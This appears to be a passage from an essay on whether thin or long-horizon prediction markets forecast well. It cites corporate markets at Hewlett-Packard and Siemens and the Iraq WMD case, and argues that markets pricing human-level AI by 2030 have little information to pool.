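Thin markets have sometimes forecast surprisingly well. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe company markets at Hewlett-Packard and Siemens with only 20 to 60 traders each. The Hewlett-Packard market forecast printer sales better than the firm's own methods, and the Siemens market correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when ordinary planning tools suggested it could be met. Page and Clemen found no sign that low volume made prices less calibrated, but they had first excluded markets with fewer than five trades or ten contracts, a cutoff some FX claims might not have met.

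There is also a general argument for trusting a market over its critics. Not every trader has to be sensible, as long as the people who move the price at the margin are trading for profit. *Prediction Without Markets* explains that if another method regularly did better, somebody could use it to take money from the market, which would correct the price. This works well for football, where traders can identify a better method within a season. Identifying a better method for predicting AI twenty years ahead would take decades, and anyone trading on it would have to keep money tied up the whole time.

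Traders also need useful information to pool, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz expect markets to do poorly where there is little of it. They give the example of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, about which traders were as wrong as the general public. In 1996, a player pricing the following year's match between a chess program and the world champion could study the program's games and ask how fast its hardware was improving, but a player pricing human-level AI by 2030 had little to go on beyond other people's guesses.
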